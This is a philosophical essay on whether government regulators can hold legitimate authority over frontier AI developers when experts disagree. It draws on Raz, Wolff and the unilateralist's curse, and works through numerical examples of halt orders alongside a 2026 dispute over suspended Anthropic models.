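# The legitimacy of AI regulatory authority under technical uncertainty and contested expertise

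## What it means for a regulator to have legitimate authority over frontier AI

"Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that develop them. Governments have begun to tell these companies what they may release and to whom, and legislators have proposed going much further. The officials who do this work have an unusual handicap, because people who know the technology well disagree about how dangerous it is and about whose knowledge counts. Political philosophers have long asked when anyone has the right to tell others what to do, and AI regulation raises that question about officials who are unsure of their facts.

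In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a newly trained model next week. The company's own scientists have worked with the model for months and think it is safe. Some outside experts believe it could give real help to people planning cyberattacks, while others think that fear is overblown. A government regulator's small technical staff has listened to both sides and cannot tell with any confidence which is right. The regulator still issues a halt order, which requires the company to hold the model back until outside testers have examined it.

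A similar case arose on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two models it had launched days earlier, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer. The letter did not specify the danger, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5. Unlike the hypothetical order, the real one recalled models already on sale and set no test for the company to pass, but the dispute that followed had most of the same elements.

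### What a regulator might direct

Part of the difficulty is defining "frontier" AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition says "could" because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them. They also conceded that nobody knows exactly where to set the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous", and that their definition was too loose for a statute.

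Lawmakers need a measurable criterion for which models a law covers. California's law, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), covers any foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and the law has a state department reconsider the definition every year. Under a definition like this one, a regulator would have authority over the model in the halt order because of the amount of computation used to train it, before anyone had examined its dangers.

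A directive tells its subjects, the people or companies it addresses, what to do, rather than leaving the choice to them as advice does. Directives can apply at several stages of a model's life. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress that would let a federal body limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability at the training stage. The same draft would put government testers inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would let a federal department order a running system slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

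A duty to report incidents places little burden on a company, while a halt order stops a launch. The reporting duty is justified even if every model turns out to be harmless, since reporting is one way to find that out. An argument that justifies the reporting duty may well be too weak to justify a halt order.

### Belief, action and three meanings of authority

Theoretical authority is expertise whose judgement gives others a reason to believe something, as when a doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe that he has pneumonia. Practical authority is the power to give others duties by issuing directives. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, start from the simplest version of the contrast, in which practical authority is authority over action rather than belief.

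The halt order concerns action, so the regulator does not have to persuade the company's scientists that the model is dangerous. They can comply fully while thinking the officials are mistaken. A laboratory with excellent testers might give every developer a strong reason to believe that a model is dangerous, yet have no power to order anyone to do anything. Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, doubt that practical authority makes sense and think governments can have only theoretical authority, about the duties people already have. If they are right, the regulator that issued the halt order has a weak claim to authority, because it does not know which experts to believe.

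Even those who accept practical authority use "authority" to mean different things. *Authority* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a liberty, a power and a right, and the halt order means something different under each.

If a regulator has only the liberty to issue and enforce orders, its officials do no wrong in sending an order and fining a company that ignores it. But the company has no duty to obey, though it may have other reasons to do what the order requires, such as a duty not to endanger strangers.

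The power to impose duties goes further. Once the regulator forbids a Tuesday release, it is wrong for the company to release the model that day, which it was previously free to do, or to obstruct the officials who enforce the order. Philosophers call the company's reason to obey "content-independent" because it comes from who gave the order, not from what the order requires. The company would have that reason even if the model were harmless. On a weaker view, the company has only a duty not to interfere. It may not hide test records from inspectors, but it breaks no duty to the regulator if it releases the model and accepts the penalty.

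The right to rule, or right to be obeyed, includes both the liberty and the power, and adds a claim: the company owes its obedience to the regulator. If the company releases a model in defiance of the order, it wrongs the regulator, and presumably the public for whom the regulator acts, much as breaking a promise wrongs the person to whom it was made. Some theorists value this kind of authority because they think that under it rulers and subjects recognise each other as free and equal.

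A credible worry about cyberattacks might be enough to permit a regulator to enforce a halt order, just as a bystander may take the car keys from someone who seems drunk. It is much less clear that the same worry gives the company a duty to obey because the regulator ordered it to. Yet in most of the debate, practical authority means the power to impose duties. Joseph Raz also uses the term this way, and his theory justifies authority by the service it does to those who obey. Authority of this kind is legitimate when it is morally justified.

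### Being obeyed, being right and being believed in

Compliance with a regulator shows very little about whether its authority is justified. Philosophers call a body a *de facto* authority when it claims the right to rule and most people go along with it, whether or not the claim is true. Anthropic complied with the June directive, but in the same statement it argued that a narrow jailbreak was no cause for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. So it accepted that a government could hold this power but denied that the order was a proper use of it. Anthropic is an interested party, but its statement shows how a company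 can comply with an order without endorsing it.

OpenAI did much the same two weeks later. At the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, but objected to the process as a long-term default, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Although a request is not a directive, a company may see little difference when the request comes from a government that has just forced a rival's models off the market.

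Legitimacy is also different from being right. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Similarly, a legitimate regulator can get the facts wrong and halt a harmless model. A newspaper columnist who demands that a dangerous model stay off the market may be correct, but has no authority to keep it off.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among subjects or the public, that an authority is justified. The sociologist Max Weber held that legitimacy consists in this belief. He traced it to tradition, faith in particular leaders and trust in legality, and thought that an order resting on it would be more stable than one resting on self-interest or habit. Researchers can measure it with polls and experiments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) follows this sociological approach and argues that recognition depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and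 answerable. It is about the power of AI systems and the firms behind them, but its criteria also apply to regulators. For example, a regulator that withholds the reasons for a decision will look arbitrary to the company affected, even if the government has good evidence.

A regulator can appear legitimate without its authority being justified. It might publish elegant reasons and hold long hearings but still be incompetent, while a competent regulator might lose the public's trust by explaining itself badly. David Beetham, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets beside Weber's, took a middle position. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. On this account, a poll showing 70% trust in the regulator would not establish its legitimacy, but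 the public's beliefs about what a regulator owes them would be part of the argument.

### Four problems that pass for one

Simple arithmetic helps separate at least four problems that are mixed together in remarks like "The experts disagree, so nobody knows whether the model is safe." Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model now leads to a disaster that outside testing would have prevented, *L* the loss in that disaster, and *C* the cost of waiting for the tests. If we compare only expected costs, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. With invented figures of $200 million for the delay and $100 billion for the disaster, the threshold is 0.002, or one in 500.

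**Unknown probabilities.** People face risk when they can estimate *p* well, as insurers can for car accidents, and uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or disputed. No one has a record of a thousand similar releases from which to estimate *p*, and the inner workings of the models offer limited help. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, goes as far as to write that nobody, including Anthropic, understands how the models really work. If the evidence allows anything from one in 100,000 to one in 50, the threshold falls inside that range and the formula gives no answer. This can happen even when every expert agrees that the range is that wide.

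Suppose that qualified experts disagree about *p*, with one group putting it at one in 50 and another at one in 100,000, each with some confidence. If the regulator takes the ordinary average, the result is about one in 100, well above the threshold, and the model stays in scope. If it uses the geometric mean, another respectable way of pooling probabilities, the result is roughly one in 2,200, and the model falls out of scope. When opinions are this far apart, a seemingly technical choice of method can decide the case.

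**Disagreement about who is an expert.** Someone also has to choose whose estimates to pool. The developer's scientists know the model best and have a stake in its release, while outsiders tend to know less and have less at stake. In the June episode, nobody had settled in advance whom the Commerce Department should listen to. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the department had tested Fable and approved it for launch, days before the department froze it. Between the approval and the freeze, researchers at Amazon reported the jailbreak they had found. Anthropic answered that rival models could do the same things, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the government should expect the same of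 OpenAI's and Google's models. The phrase "contested expertise" covers both disagreement about who is an expert and disagreement about the facts, which is one reason people confuse them.

**Disagreement about values.** Even if everyone accepted the same *p*, they could still disagree about *C* and *L*. Delay mostly hurts the company and its customers, while a disaster would mostly hurt strangers who never agreed to run the risk. Testers cannot measure how much those strangers' safety should weigh against a launch. California's lawmakers counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but no experiment could show that 50 was the right number.

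The burden of proof is also a question of values. A California state agency has proposed a power to halt AI models immediately, but only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. When experts disagree about the danger, a halt order would probably fail that standard, but it would pass easily if the company had to prove the model safe.

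How much more testing helps a regulator depends on which problem the regulator has. Testing can narrow the range for *p* and may bring the experts closer together. This is the best argument for the halt order, since the regulator can use it to find out whether the model is dangerous and need not know beforehand that it is. But testing does little when the testers' standing is in dispute, and it cannot settle how much danger strangers should have to bear.

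### Three questions about the order

A regulator's order to a frontier AI developer raises three separate questions. Can the regulator have legitimate authority over the developer at all? Is the order justified because it helps the developer do what it already has reason to do, such as not causing a catastrophe? And can the company's scientists rationally go on thinking that the regulator is wrong? A regulator may know best and still lack authority, and reasonable people can disagree with a regulator that has legitimate authority.

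A private laboratory might guide every developer better than the developers guide themselves, but few people would conclude that the laboratory may therefore forbid releases. A. John Simmons and Leslie Green think that people have a right not to have others impose duties on them, which they can give up only by consent, and helping people is not the same as having their consent. Conversely, a regulator might get its authority from a fairly elected legislature, even if its halt order protects the public and does nothing for the developer.

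Rational disagreement about a model's risks does not settle whether a regulator has authority over it, because directives govern what people do, not what they believe. A company that loses a lawsuit can have good grounds for thinking the judge misread the evidence and still owe the damages. Agreement would not create authority either. If no competent scientist could doubt that a model was dangerous, the company would have an excellent reason to withhold it, but that reason would come from the danger and would exist without any order from the regulator.

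A regulator can also be a good guide without its subjects being able to tell. Raz held that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate, and Placani criticises his theory on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The regulator in the halt order may judge releases better than the company's scientists do, but the scientists may have no reliable way to find that out, because outside experts are split and there is no long record of past halts.

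## The philosophical argument that authority is justified by serving those who obey

The scientists who received the halt order think their model is safe. If they hold it back only because an official told them to, they act against their own judgement, and the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that nobody should ever do that. Joseph Raz, in the best-known reply, argued that obeying someone else can be a sensible way to do what one already ought to do.

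### Wolff's case against obedience

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, treated authority as a right to be obeyed and defined obedience as doing what someone tells you to do because he tells you to do it. A scientist who postpones the launch because she finds the regulator's reasons for the halt order convincing has not obeyed anyone in this sense, since she is acting on an argument she might have heard from a friend.

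Wolff then argued that authority conflicts with a duty of autonomy. People can choose and reason, so they are responsible for what they do. Taking that responsibility seriously means finding out the facts, predicting the results and deciding for oneself what is right. An autonomous person can take advice only by following the reasoning herself, as a mathematician follows another's proof, and not on trust, as readers accept an explorer's account of a country they will never see. If this duty never lapses, nobody may give a government the obedience it claims as a right. Wolff concluded that no state has a right to rule, a position known as philosophical anarchism.

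Wolff's anarchist does not have to disobey orders. Wolff wrote that the anarchist might follow a captain's orders about the lifeboats on a sinking ship, because everyone else is following them and confusion would do harm. He would do the same if a passenger were shouting the orders and people happened to listen. Likewise, a company might comply with the halt order to avoid a fine, or because open defiance would wreck a useful testing programme. Wolff would not object, provided the company judged for itself whether to comply.

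Wolff's exception for doctors weakens the argument. A patient who commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes gives up his autonomy over his health, and Wolff accepted that this is sometimes reasonable. He wondered whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable to do otherwise. The mathematician's standard would also rule out much of what happens inside a frontier company. The directors who approve a launch cannot follow every step of the testers' work, and they take much of it on trust. If they may rely on their own testers, Wolff needs a further reason why they may never rely on a regulator.

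### Raz's answer, step by step

Raz accepted that obeying an authority means setting aside one's own judgement about what to do, and asked when that would be sensible. He gave his answer, the service conception, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and returned to it in the article *The Problem of Authority* (2006). There he described the problem as one of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another", and granted that his solution might look too thin because it relies on so few ideas.

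Under the dependence thesis, a directive should rest on reasons that "already independently apply" to its subjects and bear on what they should do in the circumstances (the 1986 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, taxpayers already have reason to give a fair share to the common good, and a good tax law helps them do it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, reads the thesis as also requiring the authority to try to weigh those reasons itself. An order to halt a model in order to keep strangers safe satisfies the dependence thesis if the developer already has reason to keep them safe, but an order meant to help a rival company with friends in government does not, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

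Raz added the normal justification thesis because good intentions do not make a regulator worth obeying. Under this thesis, a regulator has authority over a company if the company would probably conform better to its reasons by accepting the regulator's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to work out for itself what those reasons require. The comparison covers a series of cases, so a regulator can pass the test and still be wrong about a particular model awaiting release.

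If a regulator passes Raz's test for legitimate authority, its directives pre-empt some of the company's own reasons. Raz held that a binding order creates both a reason to do what it requires and a second-order reason not to act on certain considerations that point the other way. The dependence thesis explains why this is not simply a demand for submission. The regulator has already weighed the danger against the cost of delay, so a company that weighed those considerations again alongside the order would be counting them twice.

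Pre-emption also has limits. The Encyclopedia describes a manager whose instructions replace an employee's own view of the most efficient way to do a job, but not the employee's reasons against doing a job that is dangerous or immoral. A halt order could similarly replace the company's estimate of the risk and its wish to keep the launch date. But the company would not necessarily have to ignore a hospital that would lose a system its patients depended on, if the regulator had no authority over that question.

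Heidi Hurd and others think that pre-emption is irrational because it asks people to ignore the facts of the case in front of them. To know whether the case warrants an exception, they would have to do the deliberation that the order was supposed to replace. Raz answered that subjects should look only for clear cases. If a halt order names the wrong model because of a clerical error, the company can see that without reopening the risk assessment. This works well as long as people can tell a blunder from a disagreement. In a disputed science they may not be able to, and a laboratory that is sure the regulator has misread a test result will be tempted to call it a clear case.

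The independence condition excludes authority from matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than he would, but he should still choose his own. Kirby traces the condition to the value Raz put on people helping to shape their own lives, through projects and relationships that are valuable because they chose them. The condition gives little reason to protect a decision to release a model that could help criminals attack a power grid, because most of the consequences would fall on other people.

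These steps can answer Wolff in two ways. The first is to say that people keep their self-reliance when they obey. Raz often wrote as if they do, since they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow, just as they use it when they keep promises or rely on technical devices. The company decides for itself that it will do better under the regulator, and then stops deciding each case. This is also why Raz required that subjects be able to know that an authority is legitimate. The second is to deny that people have the duty of autonomy Wolff describes. It is then enough that the company acts well by following the regulator, whether or not it understands why.

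Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, reads Raz as answering Wolff on Wolff's own terms, and argues that even a successful reply leaves some of the tension in place, because one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. This seems right about the halt order. The scientists subject to it may have had excellent grounds for accepting the regulator's authority in general, but when the order arrives they still have to do something they think is a mistake.

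### One order, three recipients

Under the normal justification thesis, a regulator's authority depends on whether a particular subject would do better by following particular directives. The same regulator can therefore have authority over one company and not another, or over a company's cyber testing and not its pricing. Raz accepted this consequence and doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. Gur classes him as a moderate kind of anarchist because he was sceptical of a general obligation to obey the law.

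Applying the test requires knowing which reasons count. On Kirby's reading, Raz thought that reasons are facts, which generally hold whether or not anyone believes in them, and that duties to other people come from the value of those people's interests. On this view, a developer has a duty not to endanger strangers even if its board has never discussed it. A halt order could therefore serve the developer by helping it meet that duty, as well as by saving it from lawsuits and lost customers. Profit is also a reason, and a regulator that ignored it completely would be weighing the reasons badly.

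One might object that this makes "service" a strange word for what the regulator does, since it mainly helps the public while the company bears the burden. The company does get help in avoiding a wrong that it would otherwise risk committing. But someone who thinks that companies have no duties beyond the law will not accept this as a service, and will need some other justification for the halt order.

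Suppose that the regulator sends the same halt order to three companies.

The leading laboratory knows more about the model than the regulator's small staff, because it built the model and has worked with it for months, but this does not settle whether the laboratory should obey. Besides ignorance, Raz mentioned bias and weak resolve as reasons to think that someone else might judge better, and a laboratory with a launch date has reason to worry about both. The regulator may also know things that the laboratory does not, such as what other developers have found. But if the laboratory's tests are better, and its managers act on them, the regulator can add little on the narrow question of whether this model is dangerous. The independence condition does not help the laboratory much, for the reason already given.

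Unlike the laboratory, a small developer of open models, which anyone can download and run, probably cannot afford extensive tests, and it cannot recall a model that thousands of strangers have copied. It therefore stands to gain a lot from a competent regulator's judgement about danger. Its case under the independence condition is also a little better than the laboratory's, because its founders may care about open publication as a personal project, as scientists do. A permanent ban would end that project, while a halt for testing would only delay it. The order may also lack authority over the developer if the regulator learned its trade on the largest models, because its judgement about a much smaller one may be no better than the developer's.

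The third company only deploys models. It buys access from the laboratory and uses the model to answer customers' questions for, say, a bank. It has never seen the inside of the model and usually has no independent view about its danger, so it would do better to follow almost any competent tester on that question. But it probably knows more than the regulator about how the bank's customers use the system and what would happen to them if it stopped tonight. An order to suspend the model could therefore have authority over this company when a detailed order about how to run the service would have none. However, the deployer could also follow the laboratory's advice, so showing that the regulator's judgment is better than the deployer's own guesses does not show that the regulator is the best guide available.

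A law normally uses the same wording for all such companies. On the service conception, it may create a duty for the small developer and none for the laboratory, even though its text does not distinguish between them. Every company would also like to believe that it is one of the well-informed ones.

### When a developer should obey a regulator that is usually less accurate

An example with invented numbers shows how the normal justification thesis works and how easily its conclusion changes. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous. The developer's tests catch 80% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm over 10% of safe ones. The regulator catches 90% of dangerous models but also halts 30% of safe ones. Their errors are independent. Holding back a safe model does 5 units of harm, releasing a dangerous one does *H* units, and holding back a dangerous one does none.

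If the developer relies on its own tests, it releases a dangerous model with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and needlessly delays a safe one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its expected cost is

0.02*H* + 0.09 × 5 = 0.02*H* + 0.45.

Now suppose that it obeys every halt order and also continues to act on its own alarms. A dangerous model gets out only if both testers miss it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. A safe model goes out on time only if neither tester objects. That happens for 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of safe models, so the developer holds back the other 37%. The expected cost becomes

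0.002*H* + 0.9 × 0.37 × 5 = 0.002*H* + 1.665.

Obeying lowers the developer's expected loss from disasters by 0.018*H*, where *H* is the harm a disaster does, but raises its expected loss from delays by 1.215. Obeying is therefore better when *H* is greater than 1.215/0.018, or 67.5. If *H* is 100, the developer's expected loss is 2.45 if it acts on its own and about 1.87 if it obeys, so it should obey.

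| What the developer follows | Share of dangerous models it releases | Share of safe models it holds back | Expected cost when *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own tests | 20% | 10% | 2.45 |
| The regulator's verdicts only | 10% | 30% | 2.35 |
| Its own alarms and all halt orders | 2% | 37% | 1.87 |
| The same, with even odds that the regulator is uninformative | 7% | 41.5% | 2.57 |

The regulator in this example is wrong about 28% of models and the developer about only 11%, but the developer should still obey. A second tester catches most of the dangers that the first one misses, and a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a needless delay. So a regulator can pass Raz's test without being the better expert. It also needs final authority only over halts, because the developer does best if it obeys those and keeps the right to hold back a model that the regulator has cleared.

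When the developer's tests find nothing but the regulator orders a halt, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.243), or about 7%. The developer can be 93% sure that the regulator is wrong and still do better to obey, since a 7% chance of losing 100 is worse than a 93% chance of losing 5. If it obeyed only when its own tests agreed, it would release the same models as it would with no regulator, and its expected loss would go back up to 2.45. This illustrates pre-emption, because the benefit of obeying comes entirely from the cases in which the developer thinks the order is mistaken.

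The calculation supports Raz only up to a point. The order functions here as evidence, and the result would be the same if a private laboratory with the same record gave the same verdict as advice. This is one source of the objection that serving people does not give anyone a right to rule them.

The verdict also depends on the developer's confidence in the regulator's competence. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator is uninformative and orders a halt 40% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous. By the developer's estimate, the regulator now catches (90% + 40%)/2 = 65% of dangerous models and halts (30% + 40%)/2 = 35% of safe ones. If it followed both testers, the developer would release 0.2 × 0.35 = 7% of dangerous models and hold back 1 − 0.9 × 0.65 = 41.5% of safe ones. The expected loss is 0.007*H* + 1.8675, and the break-even harm rises from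 67.5 to about 109. At a harm of 100, obeying now has an expected loss of 2.57 and the developer should rely on its own tests, even though only its confidence in the regulator has changed.

The answer changes again if the developer trusts the regulator but counts only a tenth of the harm as its own, perhaps because it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage. It then ignores the order, because ignoring it scores 0.02 × 10 + 0.45 = 0.65 and obeying it scores 0.002 × 10 + 1.665 = 1.685, where lower is better. The whole harm would have to exceed 675 before such a developer obeyed. On Raz's view, the developer is wrong to leave out the other nine-tenths, which fall on people it has a duty not to endanger. It should count the full harm of 100, so the regulator has authority over it. A developer that doubts the regulator is harder to fault, because it may be responding sensibly to the evidence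 it has.

By the same calculation, a developer should obey once the harm exceeds 13.5 divided by the share of dangerous models it misses, if everything else stays fixed. For a small developer that misses 40%, this break-even harm is about 34. For an excellent laboratory that misses 5%, it is 270. At a harm of 100, only the small developer has a duty to obey. But the laboratory's models are probably also the most capable, and if one of them could do 300 units of harm, the laboratory should obey as well.

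The model's most important assumption is the one-in-ten chance of danger, a figure that experts dispute. If only one AI model in a hundred is dangerous, the break-even harm rises to about 743. The assumption that the regulator and the developer make independent errors is also generous, because two teams that run the same standard tests will tend to miss the same dangers. If the developer misses every danger the regulator misses, and their false alarms remain independent, the break-even harm is 121.5, so the developer should not obey when the harm is 100.

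The model also leaves out how developers and regulators respond to each other. A developer that expects the regulator to catch its mistakes may test less carefully, and a regulator that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for timely launches may become even more cautious. A halt can produce new evidence, which would make it more valuable than the model assumes. A delay can also deprive patients or businesses of something useful, in which case 5 is too low. Nobody has measured the error rates of a real regulator of frontier AI well enough to replace the invented ones, so a company cannot use the example to decide whether to obey, but it can use it to identify the facts it would need.

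### Coordination without better knowledge

So far, the regulator's authority has depended on its skill at spotting danger. But Raz thought that the ability to secure coordination was "a major, if not the main, factor" in the legitimacy of political authorities. A traffic authority that makes everyone drive on the left doesn't know more than drivers do about which side is better, but it is useful because each driver needs to know what the others will do.

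Frontier developers can face a problem of this kind. Suppose each thinks an extra month of testing is worth 10 because of the accidents it would prevent. Waiting costs a developer 5 if its rivals wait too, and 20 if they launch in the meantime and take its customers. Each developer then wants to do what the others do. They could all end up testing, which would leave each of them 5 better off than if they all launched. But they could also all end up launching, even though each would prefer that they all test, because none is willing to wait alone.

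A rule that makes all the developers test for a month solves the problem. They have to believe the regulator when it announces that everyone will wait, but it does not have to know more about the models than they do, or persuade anyone that the danger is greater than they thought. If the developers disagree about whether the right period is four weeks or six, the regulator can pick one, and either will be better for them than no common period. The rule rests on reasons the developers already have, which satisfies the dependence thesis, and each company does better with the rule than without it. The leading laboratory might have no reason to defer to the regulator's judgment of danger, but it has as much reason as anyone else to follow this rule.

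This is a strong argument for common rules, which some developers have requested, but it does little to justify the halt order. An order addressed to one company leaves its rivals free to launch, so the company bears the cost of 20 with no assurance that they will wait too. The June directive to Anthropic had the same defect. To defend such an order, a government must either return to the claim that it can spot danger or show that the order applies a standard that also binds the other companies.

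Even a general rule has limits. If a developer could make a fortune by launching while its rivals waited, the regulator would need to penalize violations as well as announce the rule. If the rule does not cover an important foreign rival, waiting may still cost close to 20. And if extra testing is worth only 3 to everyone, the rule coordinates the companies on testing that is not worth doing. So the regulator needs to be roughly right that testing is worthwhile, though it can be far less expert than a regulator that judges each model.

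Theorists who defend the state by its collective benefits have struggled to explain why any individual should contribute, since one person's unpaid taxes make no discernible difference to public order. Frontier AI is an easier case, because there are few developers and one defection can start the rush. Leslie Green and Raz himself raised another objection, that a reason to contribute to a collective effort seems to be an ordinary reason, to be weighed with others. If so, coordination gives a company a weighty reason to follow the rule but does not exclude its reasons for breaking it. The difference may be small in practice, because companies could not rely on one another to follow a rule that each felt free to reconsider every month.

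### The unilateralist's curse

The case for a common decision does not depend on commercial rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a problem that arises even among people who care only about the common good. Several of them can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each acts if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. The step then happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it, however many others are opposed.

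Suppose that five developers can each release a model with the same dangerous capability, and that each independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The chance that all five catch it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 67%. For *N* developers who each have a chance *p* of missing the danger, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers, it rises to 89%, so the public is much less safe even though each developer is as careful as before.

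Nobody in this example is greedy, reckless or biased, and the errors in the paper's model are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The average of many such estimates tends to be close to the truth, but release depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. The result also depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five developers used the same tests and made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would fall back to 20%.

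A developer that understood its situation could correct for the curse by asking what it should believe if it were the only one willing to release. In the earlier calculation, one model in ten is dangerous and developers raise false alarms over 10% of safe ones. With the figures from that calculation, a developer whose tests find nothing while four others all find danger should think the model is about 99% likely to be dangerous. But it may not know what the others found, or whether they are holding back for some other reason. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually manage the full reasoning, and looked for simpler rules that would do nearly as well.

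The oddest proposal from Bostrom and colleagues is that the tallest person in the group should decide. This would remove the curse, because one person of average judgement makes fewer disastrous releases than five people who can each act alone. In the example, the chance of a release drops from 67% to 20%. A majority vote lowers it to about 6%, since at least three of the five would have to miss the danger at once. The tallest developer has no special knowledge, but the others would still do better by leaving the decision to him, and they can go on thinking he is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought", which is very close to what Raz asks of those who obey.

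Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing institutions, including laws, when the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did so. A regulator could then justify taking the decision away from the most optimistic developer without claiming to be wiser than the average one. But they warn that the institution may itself be biased, and that national law may only move the problem from developers to countries, since the country with the most favorable view of a technology will be the one that permits it.

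They leave open who should take part in the decision. A vote among the developers would leave out the millions of people who might suffer from a release. It would also leave out any company that had thought the technology too dangerous to build, so the voters would already be inclined to go ahead. This is a reason to prefer a public regulator to a committee of developers, if the regulator takes account of the people who have no vote.

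The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution that all the others support. The developer that acted on both its own alarms and the regulator's had a mild version of this problem, since it held back 37% of safe models instead of 10%. If three governments could each halt a launch, and each independently halted 30% of safe models, at least one government would halt about 66% of them. The argument against letting the most optimistic developer decide applies equally to the most pessimistic official.

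The strongest objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember. They also suggest that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a healthier amount of independence.

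On this account, the case for deference depends on how strong the other pressures against acting alone are. Ellsberg had to overcome secrecy rules and his colleagues' disapproval. A developer with a finished model and impatient investors has mostly incentives to release it, so there is less reason to worry that a common rule would add to excessive caution. The historical objection is stronger for the small developer of open models, who may be the only person willing to publish something useful, and for a scientist inside a laboratory who wants to tell the public what the tests found.

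## The philosophical argument over rational disagreement with a regulator

When a company receives a halt order, its scientists can believe that the regulator is wrong, they can say so in public, and the company can release the model anyway. Joseph Raz's theory, in which a binding order pre-empts some of the company's own reasons, rules out only the release. Whether the scientists are rational to keep disbelieving the regulator is a question about evidence, which philosophers address in a separate literature.

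### What an order excludes

Hurd's *Challenging Authority* quotes Raz as writing that authority involves "no surrender of judgment in the sense of refraining from forming a judgment". Under the halt order, the company may not use its low estimate of the danger as a reason to release the model, but its scientists may keep the estimate, refine it and argue about it. The regulator also has no claim on their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state is rightly satisfied when people do what its directives require, so a company can comply fully even if it resents the order.

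Speaking is a harder case because it is an action. But the belief that the model is safe can be a reason for several actions, and the halt order excludes it only as a reason for continuing the halted work. The company can still cite it in an appeal or a newspaper article. To prevent that, the regulator would have to issue a second order, which would be harder to defend because whether to speak on a public question is close to the kind of matter that people should decide for themselves. There are exceptions, such as a scientist who proves her point by publishing a working method of attack and so does some of the harm that the halt was meant to prevent.

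In Hurd's scheme, a request adds a new reason to those a person already has and leaves him to weigh them all, while a command is meant to settle the matter. On this view, when the US administration asked OpenAI in June to limit its new model to approved customers, the company was entitled to weigh its doubts about the process and decline.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's exception for clear cases depends on a distinction between clear mistakes and great ones. His example, as Hurd reports it, is a sum of thirty numbers, one of them a decimal fraction and the rest whole. Anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong, although it may be out by less than one. A total that is out by several thousand can look plausible until someone adds the column again. On Raz's view, a clear mistake defeats an authority's claim to obedience, but a great mistake that takes laborious checking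 to find does not.

The halt order could contain a clear mistake, such as citing test results from an earlier version of the model. But the company is probably more worried that the regulator has mistaken a contrived test for a realistic one, or overestimated the skill of the criminals who would use the model. These errors could be enormous, but nobody can show that they are errors without arguing through the whole risk assessment.

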